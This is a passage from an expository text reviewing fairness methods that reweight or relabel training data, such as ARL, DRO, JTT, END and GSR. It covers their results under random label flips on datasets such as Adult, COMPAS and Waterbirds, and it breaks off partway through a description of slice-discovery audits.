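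An adversary with enough capacity could compute the learner's prediction h(x) and compare it with the label y. It could then identify every example where the two differ, including those where the prediction is correct and the label is wrong. ARL would then give more weight to high-loss examples wherever they occur, as DRO does. A linear adversary cannot reproduce a network with hidden layers, so its simplicity keeps ARL from becoming a version of DRO.

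### Income, bar exams and re-arrest

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three public data sets. Adult has 40,701 census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. LSAC has 27,479 law school records for predicting who passes the bar exam. COMPAS has 7,215 criminal records for predicting who will be re-arrested within two years.

The researchers removed race and sex from the data and used them only to score the finished models. They trained on 70% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results of ten runs with different starting weights. They tuned every method except one version of DRO for overall performance, and gave the competing models extra hidden units to make up for the adversary's parameters.

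The score was *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each data set, the table shows the lowest AUC among groups defined by race, sex or both, and then the AUC of the smallest group.

| Method | Adult lowest | Adult smallest | LSAC lowest | LSAC smallest | COMPAS lowest | COMPAS smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
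| ERM | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.790 | 0.824 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| DRO, tuned as its inventors advise | 0.843 | 0.891 | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.933 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| Weights by known group | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Weights by known group and label | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.764 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.942 | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

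Compared with ERM, ARL raised the lowest group's AUC by 1.4 points (a point is 0.01) on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC. On COMPAS, the lowest group's AUC fell by 1.6 points, from 0.674 to 0.658, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as "no notable difference". The smallest group's AUC rose by 6.7 points on Adult, 0.8 on LSAC and 1.1 on COMPAS. Overall AUC rose by about one point on Adult and LSAC and fell by half a point on COMPAS.

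ARL also did better on Adult and LSAC than the two methods that weight each person by the inverse of their group's frequency, although those methods use everyone's group membership. Lahoti and colleagues' explanation is that inverse-frequency weighting gives all members of a small group the same weight, while ARL adds weight only where the learner performs poorly. On COMPAS, however, inverse-frequency weighting gave the worst-off group an AUC about two points higher than ARL did.

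The comparison with DRO is less convincing. DRO becomes ERM when its limit on reweighting is tight enough, so a wide search for the best overall AUC should have found a setting about as good as ERM. But DRO tuned this way had an overall AUC of 0.709 on LSAC, compared with 0.813 for ERM. This suggests that the search range, which came from the paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, or some other part of the setup did not suit DRO on these data. A reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues asked for a data set on which DRO's benefits were apparent.

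A separate comparison used MinDiff, which narrows the gap in false positive rates between known groups. MinDiff kept the gap between the sexes at 5 percentage points or less, but its lowest group AUC on Adult was 0.835, below ERM's 0.867. A smaller gap therefore does not always mean a higher AUC for the worst-off group. On LSAC, MinDiff's lowest group AUC was 0.805, slightly better than ARL's.

### Who gained on Adult

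Nearly all of ARL's improvement on Adult went to women. Their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.930, while that of men rose from 0.882 to 0.885. The smallest group, black women, went from 0.875 to 0.942. White men then had the lowest score, at 0.881, up from 0.879. DRO tuned for overall AUC did almost as well for women, at 0.928, but lowered the score for men to 0.873. ARL's avoidance of such a loss is consistent with its objective, half of which is the ordinary average.

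The gains may have more to do with rare labels than with neglected groups. Only 23% of the people in Adult have a positive label, meaning a high income. ARL gave high weights to all of them, even those the learner classified correctly. In another test, the researchers varied the share of women with high incomes in the training data. When the share was 10%, women with high incomes had a much larger average weight than other women, and the difference shrank as the share rose.

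Results from the two methods that use everyone's group membership also suggest that part of ARL's gain came from correcting for rare positives. Weighting by group alone raised the AUC for black women by 0.8 points, while weighting by group and label raised it by 5.7 points. Weighting by label alone would show how much of ARL's 6.7-point gain came from this correction, but Lahoti and colleagues do not report that comparison.

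### Flipping labels at random

Lahoti and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect ARL and DRO. They flipped a share of Adult's training labels uniformly at random, trained both methods, and measured the AUC for women on a test set with the original labels. They repeated this ten times for each share. DRO's parameter α, the size of the smallest group it protects, was 0.2.

ARL and DRO performed almost equally when fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but DRO's performance dropped sharply above 20%. This threshold makes sense if wrong labels have the highest losses. The CVaR version of DRO puts all its weight on the worst fifth of the data, which can consist entirely of mislabeled examples once 20% of the labels are wrong. ARL always keeps half its weight on the ordinary average, so mislabeled examples cannot receive all the weight.

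But the test does not support the claim that ARL finds patterned errors and ignores random ones. If ARL did this, it should have outperformed DRO at the more realistic rates of 5% or 10% flipped labels. Lahoti and colleagues concede that both methods "cannot distinguish between true and noisy labels".

ARL tends to give more weight to positive labels, which helps explain this. Suppose random noise flips 10% of the labels in a data set of 10,000 people, 23% of whom are truly positive. This turns 230 positives into negatives and 770 negatives into positives, so 27% of the 2,840 recorded positives are wrong. In the original experiment on Adult, ARL's weights clustered near 1 and near 4. If recorded positives have a weight of 4 and recorded negatives a weight of 1, the wrong labels' share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 18%.

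### Rules that use the label

Random flips look scattered in a plot of the inputs, as in the toy example of orange and green points. But the adversary also has the recorded label, which makes some random flips easy to describe. Suppose 10,000 people share a feature value x = 0, their true labels are all negative, and a clerk flips 10% of the labels. A rule that uses only x cannot isolate the 1,000 people with flipped labels, because all 10,000 have the same x, but the rule "x = 0 and the recorded label is positive" selects exactly those 1,000. This rule is linear, so a linear adversary can use it.

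| Adversary's function f | Weight of a flipped label | Weight of a correct label | Flips' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on x only | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 if positive, 0.1 if negative | 6 | 1.56 | 30% |
| 1 if positive, 0 if negative | 11 | 1 | 55% |

The last column also gives the probability of a positive label that a flexible learner would predict under those weights. If these 10,000 people were the entire data set, the game would settle at a prediction of 50%, because the adversary raises the weight of whichever label has the higher loss, which is the positives below 50% and the negatives above it. ERM would predict 10%, and the correct prediction is zero. In a larger data set, the adversary may find a region with higher losses and give these flips little extra weight.

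A linear adversary cannot catch every kind of flip at once. If we add 10,000 people with x = 1 whose true labels are all positive, and also flip 10% of their labels, the wrong labels are the positives at x = 0 and the negatives at x = 1. No single linear rule covers both sets without including correct labels, but a network with one hidden layer can represent one that does. This may be another reason a linear adversary did best.

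An adversary that used only the inputs would leave random flips at about their original share of the weight, apart from chance clusters, but it would be less powerful. In the toy example, the errors occur among positives at the bottom of the plot, and a rule based only on position would also raise the weight of the negatives there. Such an adversary also could not raise the weight of rare positives throughout the data, which was apparently a large part of ARL's benefit on Adult.

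Weights that depend on the label also cause errors when every label is correct. Suppose 10% of a group's members truly default on their loans. If defaulters have a weight of 6 and everyone else 1.56, a flexible learner will predict a default rate of 30%. Weights that depend only on the inputs would leave its prediction at 10%. AUC may not reveal this error, because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and multiplying everyone's odds of default by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. But a lender who rejects applicants with a predicted risk above 20% would turn the whole group away.

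In an appendix, Lahoti and colleagues partly tested the label's role. They gave the adversary race and sex in place of the other features, with and without the label. On Adult, adding the label raised the smallest group's AUC from 0.879 to 0.907. On LSAC and COMPAS, it changed the scores of the lowest-scoring and smallest groups by at most 0.6 points. The paper calls access to the label crucial, but only the Adult result gives that claim much support. None of the adversaries used the ordinary features without the label, though random label flips should affect that version least.

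A later method by Chakrabarti, called Sure, comes closer to that version. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Sure sorts examples into bins by the classifier's internal representation of them and selects the bin with the highest error. It merges this bin with its neighbours to form a large enough region, then gives every example in the region more weight in the next round, including those the classifier gets right. If no region's error rate is statistically significant, the next round uses equal weights.

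In the example with x = 0, weighting everyone would leave the flips at 10% of the region's weight. It also protects the correct labels that contradict a flip. However, a significantly high error rate may still be irreducible, and the test has to allow for the number of bins searched. Wang and colleagues report Chakrabarti's criticism that ARL may lose track of subgroups because the pattern of errors changes during training and between data sets.

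### The reviewers and COMPAS

Before publication, a reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues wrote that the adversary may simply identify outliers unless it learns a smooth function, and asked whether this was why the linear version performed best. The reviewer suggested plotting the regions found by adversaries of different sizes. Lahoti and colleagues agreed that this was a risk and proposed checking for overfitting by looking at the distribution of the learned weights. This check can miss overfitting to label noise, because the rule "x = 0 and positive" would also produce two distinct clusters of weights while selecting only flipped labels.

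The longest dispute was about COMPAS. To measure how easily an adversary could find the groups, Lahoti and colleagues had trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the remaining features and the label. Its accuracies were as follows.

| Data set | Accuracy for race | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAC | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Lahoti and colleagues concluded that the groups in COMPAS were less identifiable, and gave this as one reason ARL did not help there. A second reviewer found the result surprising and worrying, since prior records and arrests are known to reflect racial bias. If race is not identifiable even in such data, the method may miss the groups that matter most in other applications. The summary of the reviews called a clear explanation "of critical importance". Lahoti and colleagues replied that the demographic signals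 in COMPAS are probably too weak to predict the groups well, and acknowledged that they had not studied this formally.

Accuracy is a poor measure of identifiability here, because always guessing the largest group gives an accuracy equal to that group's share of the data. About nine tenths of the white and black people in Adult are white, so an accuracy of 0.90 for race is no better than always guessing "white". About four fifths of the people in COMPAS are men, so 0.78 for sex is slightly worse than always guessing "man". Sex in Adult is clearly identifiable, since the model reached 0.84 when about two thirds of the people are men, and this fits the large gains for women. The figures for race do not show that Adult and COMPAS differ in identifiability.

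Results in the appendix also weaken the explanation based on identifiability. When Lahoti and colleagues gave the adversary race, sex and the label, the lowest group's AUC on COMPAS was 0.681, only 0.7 points above ERM. Weighting by known group gave 0.679. So even methods that could identify the groups perfectly improved little on ERM.

Lahoti and colleagues also suspected that noisy labels were responsible. This is plausible because an arrest record is an imperfect measure of whether somebody committed a crime. High irreducible error would have the same effect, and the available features may contain little more information about who will be re-arrested. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations, because COMPAS has one recorded outcome per person and no independent check of it.

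### Replications and face photographs

In *Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Fihey and Messin describe an attempt to reproduce the original paper's results. They first ran the original code with its default settings and got overall AUCs of 0.497 on Adult, 0.518 on LSAC and 0.536 on COMPAS, about the same as guessing. Tuning the settings improved the scores. They then wrote their own version in PyTorch, which scored close to the published results on Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS, all of its scores were below that of the ERM model in the original paper.

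None of the improvements over their own baseline was statistically significant at the 5% level. ARL may still have an effect, because a gain of one point can easily miss that threshold in a small number of runs. In the original experiments, the 6.7-point gain for black women on Adult was much larger than the standard deviation across runs, which was 2.4 points for ERM and 1.3 for ARL. But those runs differed only in the model's starting weights, so they do not show how much the gain would vary with different people in the test set. That variation matters most for small groups.

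In *Reproducibility Project*, TomFrederik also re-implemented ARL in PyTorch and extended it to EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Images are a harder test of the restriction to simple rules, because a linear function of raw pixels can describe few meaningful groups. An adversary for images usually needs features that another network has extracted.

Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested ARL on features of this kind in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*. They used LFWA, a set of 13,233 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as black hair or a big nose. They removed "male" and "young" from training and averaged the results over the other attributes. ARL's accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 84.5% for their own method. The average accuracy gap between men and women was 9.4 points with ARL and 7.4 with their method. Between young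 and older people, it was 6.7 points with ARL and 5.0 with their method.

Their method looks for simple regions differently. To train a classifier for one target attribute, it first measures how much an ordinary classifier's accuracy differs between people with and without each of the other attributes. It selects the attribute with the largest difference, then trains the network to separate the combinations of that attribute and the target, such as attractive people with and without a big nose. It can also select a second attribute that is statistically independent of the first. Choosing attributes at random instead gave larger gaps between groups and lower accuracy.

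The comparison with ARL was uneven. Their method used the extra attribute labels to learn new image features, while ARL received features from networks already trained in the ordinary way. The table comparing the two also leaves out ERM, so it does not show whether ARL improved on ordinary training. It reports gaps and average accuracy, whereas ARL is designed to raise the score of the worst-off group.

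It is also unclear how much the new method benefits from finding hidden groups. On CelebA, a larger set of face photographs, the attribute it selected for predicting gray hair had a correlation of only 0.11 with gender, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 5.9 points to 3.4, almost as low as the 3.3 points that Majumdar and colleagues achieved by training with the actual gender labels. Overall accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.0%, so part of the benefit may have come from better features for everyone.

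## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Researchers who flip labels themselves know which ones are wrong, so they can measure how much the wrong labels distort training and whether a method avoids them. Most flip labels uniformly at random. In these experiments, several methods that help minority groups when the labels are accurate do worse than ordinary training once 10% or 20% of the labels are wrong.

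### Cleaning a data set and corrupting it again

To find out why DRO often performs poorly in practice, Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,049 COMPAS records with ERM and with two forms of DRO, CVaR and chi-square. Both forms were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy swung widely during training even though their loss fell steadily. They then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained that model, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were gone. On the remaining 4,049, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM changed only slightly, but DRO became inaccurate and erratic again. Lahoti and colleagues saw a similar collapse on Adult once more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

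The flipping test is better evidence than the removal test because nobody knows what the 1,000 removed examples were. ERM is right about only 69% of people in COMPAS, so it must also disagree with many accurate records. The removed examples may have included wrong labels, people whose behavior nobody could have predicted, and members of a minority whom the model misjudged. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may miss some outliers and discard some valid examples.

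They then tested DORO, which drops the examples with the highest losses in each batch before applying DRO. The table gives the worst group's accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and the CivilComments task is to recognize toxic online comments.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.1 |
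| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |

DORO clearly improves on CVaR for CelebA. On CivilComments the intervals overlap, and on COMPAS the gain over ERM is only 0.3 points.

These scores also depend on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose which version of each model to keep. The choice matters because the worst group's accuracy on CelebA varied widely between rounds of training, with a standard deviation of 21 points for CVaR and 17 for DORO. They tried choosing the model without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR loss, but found no satisfactory rule.

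DORO did best on CelebA when it dropped 0.5% of the examples, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that this is close to the true share of outliers. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the dropped examples could include more than half of it. The gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that this did not happen, but a count of the dropped examples by group would have shown whether it did. DORO worked best with α, the size of the smallest group that DRO is meant to protect, set to about 25%. DRO's guarantee at that setting does not cover a group of 0.8%, so the theory does not explain the improvement.

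### Retraining on an error set

Other methods train two models. The best known is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It collects the training examples that the first model gets wrong, called the *error set*, adds extra copies of them to the data, and trains a second model on the result. The method assumes that the first model learns a shortcut that works for the majority, such as classifying a bird by its background, so that its errors are mostly minority examples.

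Label noise breaks this assumption. Suppose a data set has 10,000 examples, 5% of them from a minority. The first model is wrong about half of the minority and right about everyone else, so the error set contains 250 useful examples. If label noise flips 10% of the majority's labels, the error set gains 950 mislabeled examples, which make up 79% of the new total.

As in the earlier example with a weight of 19 per error, the extra copies can make the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones. For a flip rate η, the two balance at a weight of (1 − η)/η per error, which is 9 at 10% flips, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. Above that weight, the wrong answer becomes the better one to learn for most of the population.

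*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA. It compared ERM and JTT with three other methods. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased model has a high loss. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) learns to guess group membership from a small set with group labels. END is the paper's own method. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent at four flip rates.

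| Method | Waterbirds 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

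On Waterbirds with 20% of labels flipped, JTT's accuracy over all groups was 13.5%. Random guessing gives 50% on a two-class task, so the model must have learned the opposite answer for most photographs, as the balance point predicts. The damage varied between methods and data sets. LfF's performance collapsed on CelebA with 10% of labels flipped but barely changed on Waterbirds.

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found similar failures in SELF and RAD, two newer methods that retrain only the last layer of a network. RAD gives extra weight to an error set, while SELF retrains only on the errors with the highest losses. On Waterbirds, SELF's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% with clean labels to 7.6% with 10% of labels flipped. In the example above, every majority member of the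 error set has a wrong label, so retraining only on that set gives the model no correct labels for the majority.

A noise-robust loss function does not solve this problem. As Stromberg and colleagues point out, if the first model resists fitting wrong labels, its predictions will differ from those labels, so the mislabeled examples still end up in the error set. Making the first model more robust to noise can therefore make the error set worse. A method needs some other signal to tell mislabeled examples from minority examples.

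### Selecting uncertain predictions

END, short for entropy-based debiasing, selects examples by how uncertain the first model is about them. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. If the model gives the two classes 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. The formula does not use the recorded label, so flipping a label after training does not affect the score.

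Flipped labels can still affect the score if the first model memorizes them during training. Oh and colleagues therefore replace cross-entropy with a loss of 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. The slope of this loss is always −2, so improbable labels get no more weight than probable ones. They also penalize overconfidence and average the predictions of several versions of the model. END then adds copies of the examples with unusually high entropy to the training set and trains an ordinary second model on it.

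A theorem in the paper supports the choice of entropy for linear models with many independent yes-or-no features and uniform flips. Under the theorem's assumptions, wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among examples with high losses. On Waterbirds with 30% flips, up to 30% of the photographs that END selected came from the minority, which was 5% of the data. END's worst-group accuracy was 81.8%, one point below its score with clean labels. With clean labels, JTT and SSA did better than END on Waterbirds.

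Entropy can fail to detect a group that the model misjudges with confidence. In the earlier two-town example, every prediction is 5% or 95%, so the entropy is 0.20 for everyone, including the residents of Northtown's neglected district. The penalty on overconfidence is meant to prevent this, but it cannot guarantee that the model is uncertain in the right places. Entropy is also high when the inputs do not determine the answer, and giving those examples extra weight cannot remove that irreducible error. Oh and colleagues suggest separating the model's own uncertainty from the uncertainty due to noisy data, which END does not do.

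### Comparing an example with its neighbors

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for a neglected group. For each example, they find the k examples with the most similar internal features in a trained network, and replace the example's label with the most common label among these neighbors. They then run RAD or SELF on the corrected labels.

If all the neighbors truly belong to one class and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a vote among 15 neighbors gives the wrong label about 0.4% of the time. With 30% flipped, this rises to 5%, so noisier data require more neighbors. The vote can also separate the two towns if the features reflect addresses. In Southtown, a flipped label differs from its neighbors' labels. In Northtown, the correct labels of residents in the neglected district match each other, so the vote doesn't change them.

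The table shows how the vote affects worst-group accuracy, in percent. The last row is a comparison method that uses correct group labels to weight each group by its true size.

| Method | Waterbirds 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| SELF after the vote | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
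| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD after the vote | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| Known groups | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |

RAD with the vote also scores higher than END on both data sets, but the comparison is uneven. Stromberg and colleagues used features from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data used to train the last layer. They took END's scores from the paper by Oh and colleagues, who trained the whole network on noisy data. Stromberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that features withstand label noise fairly well, but their experiments do not test this.

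Waterbirds is also an easy test for the vote. The last-layer data come from the validation set, where the type of bird no longer correlates with the background, so waterbirds over land are not rare among waterbirds. The vote is riskier for a small group in ordinary training data. Suppose five correctly labeled photographs of an unusual waterbird have features close to those of landbirds. In a vote among 15 neighbors, each has at most four neighbors that share its label and at least 11 that are landbirds. The vote would therefore relabel all five as landbirds, creating a systematic error in the group the method was meant to protect.

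Stromberg and colleagues saw signs of this problem on a dataset of colored handwritten digits, where each class forms several small clusters. Repeating the vote or using too many neighbors made the labels less accurate, so the researchers used fewer neighbors.

### Clusters within a class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses similar features to look for whole groups. It trains an ordinary model, divides the examples of each class into clusters, and trains a second model to minimize the average loss of the worst cluster. The researchers explain that this can work because a model's prediction depends only on its features, so if it is more accurate on one group in a class than on another, the features of the two groups must differ.

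With clean labels, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. The clusters were far from pure. The one that best matched waterbirds over land contained 91% of that group, but the group made up only 19% of the cluster. On CelebA, training with the true groups gave 89.3%, and GEORGE reached 87.3% when the researchers clustered features from a network trained on a much larger collection of images. The quality of the features therefore limited the result more than clustering itself did.

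The main experiments do not include flipped labels, which would probably cause trouble because mislabeled examples can also differ in their features from the rest of their recorded class. Suppose a clerk flips 10% of the labels among 5,000 waterbirds and 5,000 landbirds. The 5,000 photographs recorded as waterbirds now include 500 landbirds, whose features resemble those of other landbirds if the network has not memorized the flips. Clustering within the recorded class can gather these 500 into a separate cluster with a very high loss. The second model then has to fit one cluster of landbirds labeled "landbird" and another labeled "waterbird". Its worst loss is lowest when it predicts 50% for both, so the method would ruin an accurate classifier. Clustering all examples together, regardless of recorded label, would avoid this, but a cluster might then mix examples from different classes.

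### Using a small clean set as a guide

A trainer who has a small set of reliable labels can check whether a training example helps the model on that set. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR), which does this for the last layer of a network. GSR trains the network on most of the data and holds back a part, such as a tenth. It then repeatedly retrains the last layer on the held-back examples and adjusts each one's weight to lower the loss on the worst-off groups in a separate target set, which has correct class and group labels.

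The adjustment uses an *influence function*, which estimates how the target loss changes when example i gets slightly more weight:

−g_target · H⁻¹ · g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the last layer's parameters, g_target is the gradient of the target loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An example gets more weight if fitting it better would also lower the target loss.

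Suppose the true label is 1 for everyone in two groups. The model gives label 1 a probability of 20% in a neglected group and 90% in a well-served one. If the last layer has a separate parameter for each group, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the prediction minus the label. The table leaves out H, which here changes the size of each effect but not its sign.

| Group | Recorded label | Loss | Effect of extra weight on the target loss |
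|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | Correct | 1.61 | −0.64 |
| Neglected | Flipped | 0.22 | +0.16 |
| Well served | Correct | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Well served | Flipped | 2.30 | +0.09 |

The sign of the effect separates correct labels from flipped ones in both groups, which no threshold on the loss can do. In the neglected group, the flipped labels have low losses because they match the model's mistakes. A filter that discards high-loss examples would therefore keep that group's flipped labels and remove its correct ones.

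Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-back data and left the target and validation sets unchanged. A figure in their paper shows that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all minority examples with flipped labels received a weight close to zero. This is direct evidence that the method separated mislabeled minority examples from useful ones in the same group.

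However, someone with such a target set can also train on it directly and avoid the noisy data. A simpler method called DFR retrains only the last layer, using a group-balanced sample from the same kind of labeled set. With clean labels, DFR and GSR both reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, and DFR reached 88.3% on CelebA against 87.0% for GSR. GSR did better on two text datasets, by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments. The reweighted data therefore help on some tasks, but the tests with flipped labels do not show whether data with 40% wrong labels still add anything to the clean set.

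### Selecting losses that stay high

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* relies on minority examples having high losses more consistently than mislabeled examples do. Its method, CreDRO, trains several models, each on a different share of every batch, chosen by highest loss. With five models and the default setting, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%.

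The test with flipped labels measured how well disagreement among the models distinguishes CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of images, not accuracy on any neglected group. When the other images were house numbers, selecting by loss gave an AUC of 92.2% with 10% of labels flipped and 88.9% with 20%, compared with 88.7% and 83.8% for random selection. When they were images of clothing and 20% of labels were flipped, selecting by loss scored 89.8%, lower than the 93.3% of an earlier method that also uses DRO.

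CreDRO's resistance to noise may also have a simpler explanation. Training on the half of the data with the highest losses can at most double the share of wrong labels, from 20% to 40%, even if that half always includes every mislabeled example. Because the flips are spread among CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correct label would still be by far the most common one for each kind of photograph. With two classes, the correct label would lead by only 60% to 40%. The result therefore does not show that selecting high-loss examples is safe in methods like JTT, which may give errors much more weight.

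### Who needs clean labels and group labels

Most of these methods (JTT, DORO, END and RAD with the vote) train without group labels but still use them to choose the final model. GSR also uses them to set the weights. GEORGE needs no group labels, because it chooses the model version that does best on its worst cluster.

Uniform flips in the validation set would have only a limited effect on that choice because, as shown earlier, they narrow differences in error rate without changing the order, though they do make small groups harder to compare. Clean labels matter more for GSR, because the target set determines which training examples count as correct. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a trainer with a limited labeling budget should spend more of it on the quality of that set.

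### Minority groups under noise-aware training

Methods designed only to resist label noise can leave minority groups unprotected, because many of them treat high losses as a sign of wrong labels.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested three noise-aware methods on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They created a 30% minority group by inverting some of the images, then measured each group's calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities matched the labels. Calibration held up for the majority until about a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive to label errors even at low rates. The groups are artificial and the test covers calibration, not accuracy, but it shows that noise-aware training can protect one group much better than another.

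Ordinary training has a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels uniformly in several data sets with groups defined by sex or race. Flipping just 5% of labels could significantly change calibration error, though large neural networks were less sensitive than smaller models. In every data set, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's. The researchers suggest that the majority still has enough correct labels to learn from. This fits the earlier formula, in which the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². A learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples at 10% flips as with clean labels, and about 6 times as many at 30%, which a small group may not have.

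Wrong labels in the test data affect audits as well. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the test labels in an income data set and left the model unchanged. The model's measured calibration error changed by at least 20%, and the minority was again more affected. An auditor could therefore see a gap between groups grow or shrink even though the model had not changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also adapted influence functions to estimate how each training label affects a chosen group's calibration. They report that their method was 10% to 40% better than methods based on overall loss at finding the training examples that improve such group measures. Like GSR, the method requires group labels for the examples that guide the search.

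### Noise that is not uniform

Real labeling errors are rarely uniform. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) tested a method called *LiLAW* on labels with less uniform errors. LiLAW weights each example using the model's confidence in the recorded label and its confidence in its own top choice. Three parameters control how much weight goes to easy, moderate and hard examples. The method updates these parameters after every training batch, using a validation set that may itself contain wrong labels.

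LiLAW raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when half of the labels were wrong. The errors were asymmetric, meaning that some mistakes were more likely than others. On Clothing-1M, which has natural label errors, LiLAW reached 71.4%, about 2.2 points above ordinary training. Neither result is broken down by subgroup, so accuracy could have fallen for a minority even though the average rose.

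With two classes, LiLAW cannot distinguish a neglected group from randomly flipped labels. If the model's confidence in the recorded label is q, its confidence in its top choice is the larger of q and 1 − q. Both numbers can be computed from the loss, so the method must treat Northtown and Southtown alike. With more classes it has slightly more information, but still none about which region an example comes from. Moturu and colleagues found a related weakness in the part of the weight that responds to hard examples. It gave high scores to many mislabeled examples, but also to difficult ones with correct labels.

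Oh and colleagues come closer to testing both problems, using measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. These measurements contain natural noise because laboratories work under different conditions. They grouped the data by drug and by protein and compared the average squared error for the worst group. On one data set, ERM had an error of 0.86. Retraining with extra copies of the examples with the highest losses raised it to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79. The difference between END and ERM is within the variation between runs, but the increase from retraining suggests that extra weight on high losses can also hurt the worst group when the noise is natural.

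Methods that handle uniform flips well could still fail when the noise is concentrated in one group. If 60% of the labels in a district are wrong, a majority vote among 15 neighbors from the district is wrong about 79% of the time, so correcting labels by this vote adds errors. A clean target set could reveal the problem, but only if it includes enough people from that district.

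## Audits of the regions that error-finding tools report

Researchers who flip labels or plant a shortcut in a data set know which errors have a pattern. In real data, such as a hospital's X-rays or a company's customer records, nobody knows this in advance. An auditor has to find the regions where a model fails, then work out whether each one reflects a problem with the model, chance variation in the sample or a batch of wrong labels.

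### How slice discovery works

Researchers call a region a *slice* if its members share something that a person can recognize, such as chest X-rays without a drain. *Slice discovery* is the automatic search for slices where a model makes many errors. It is most useful for images, sound and text, where no column in a table records the feature that matters. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a widely used tool of this kind. An audit with it has four steps:

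1. *Embed.* The auditor takes labeled examples that the model did not train on and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples get similar numbers. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which place images and written phrases in the same space.
2. *Cluster.* The tool groups examples that resemble each other both in content and in how the model errs on them.
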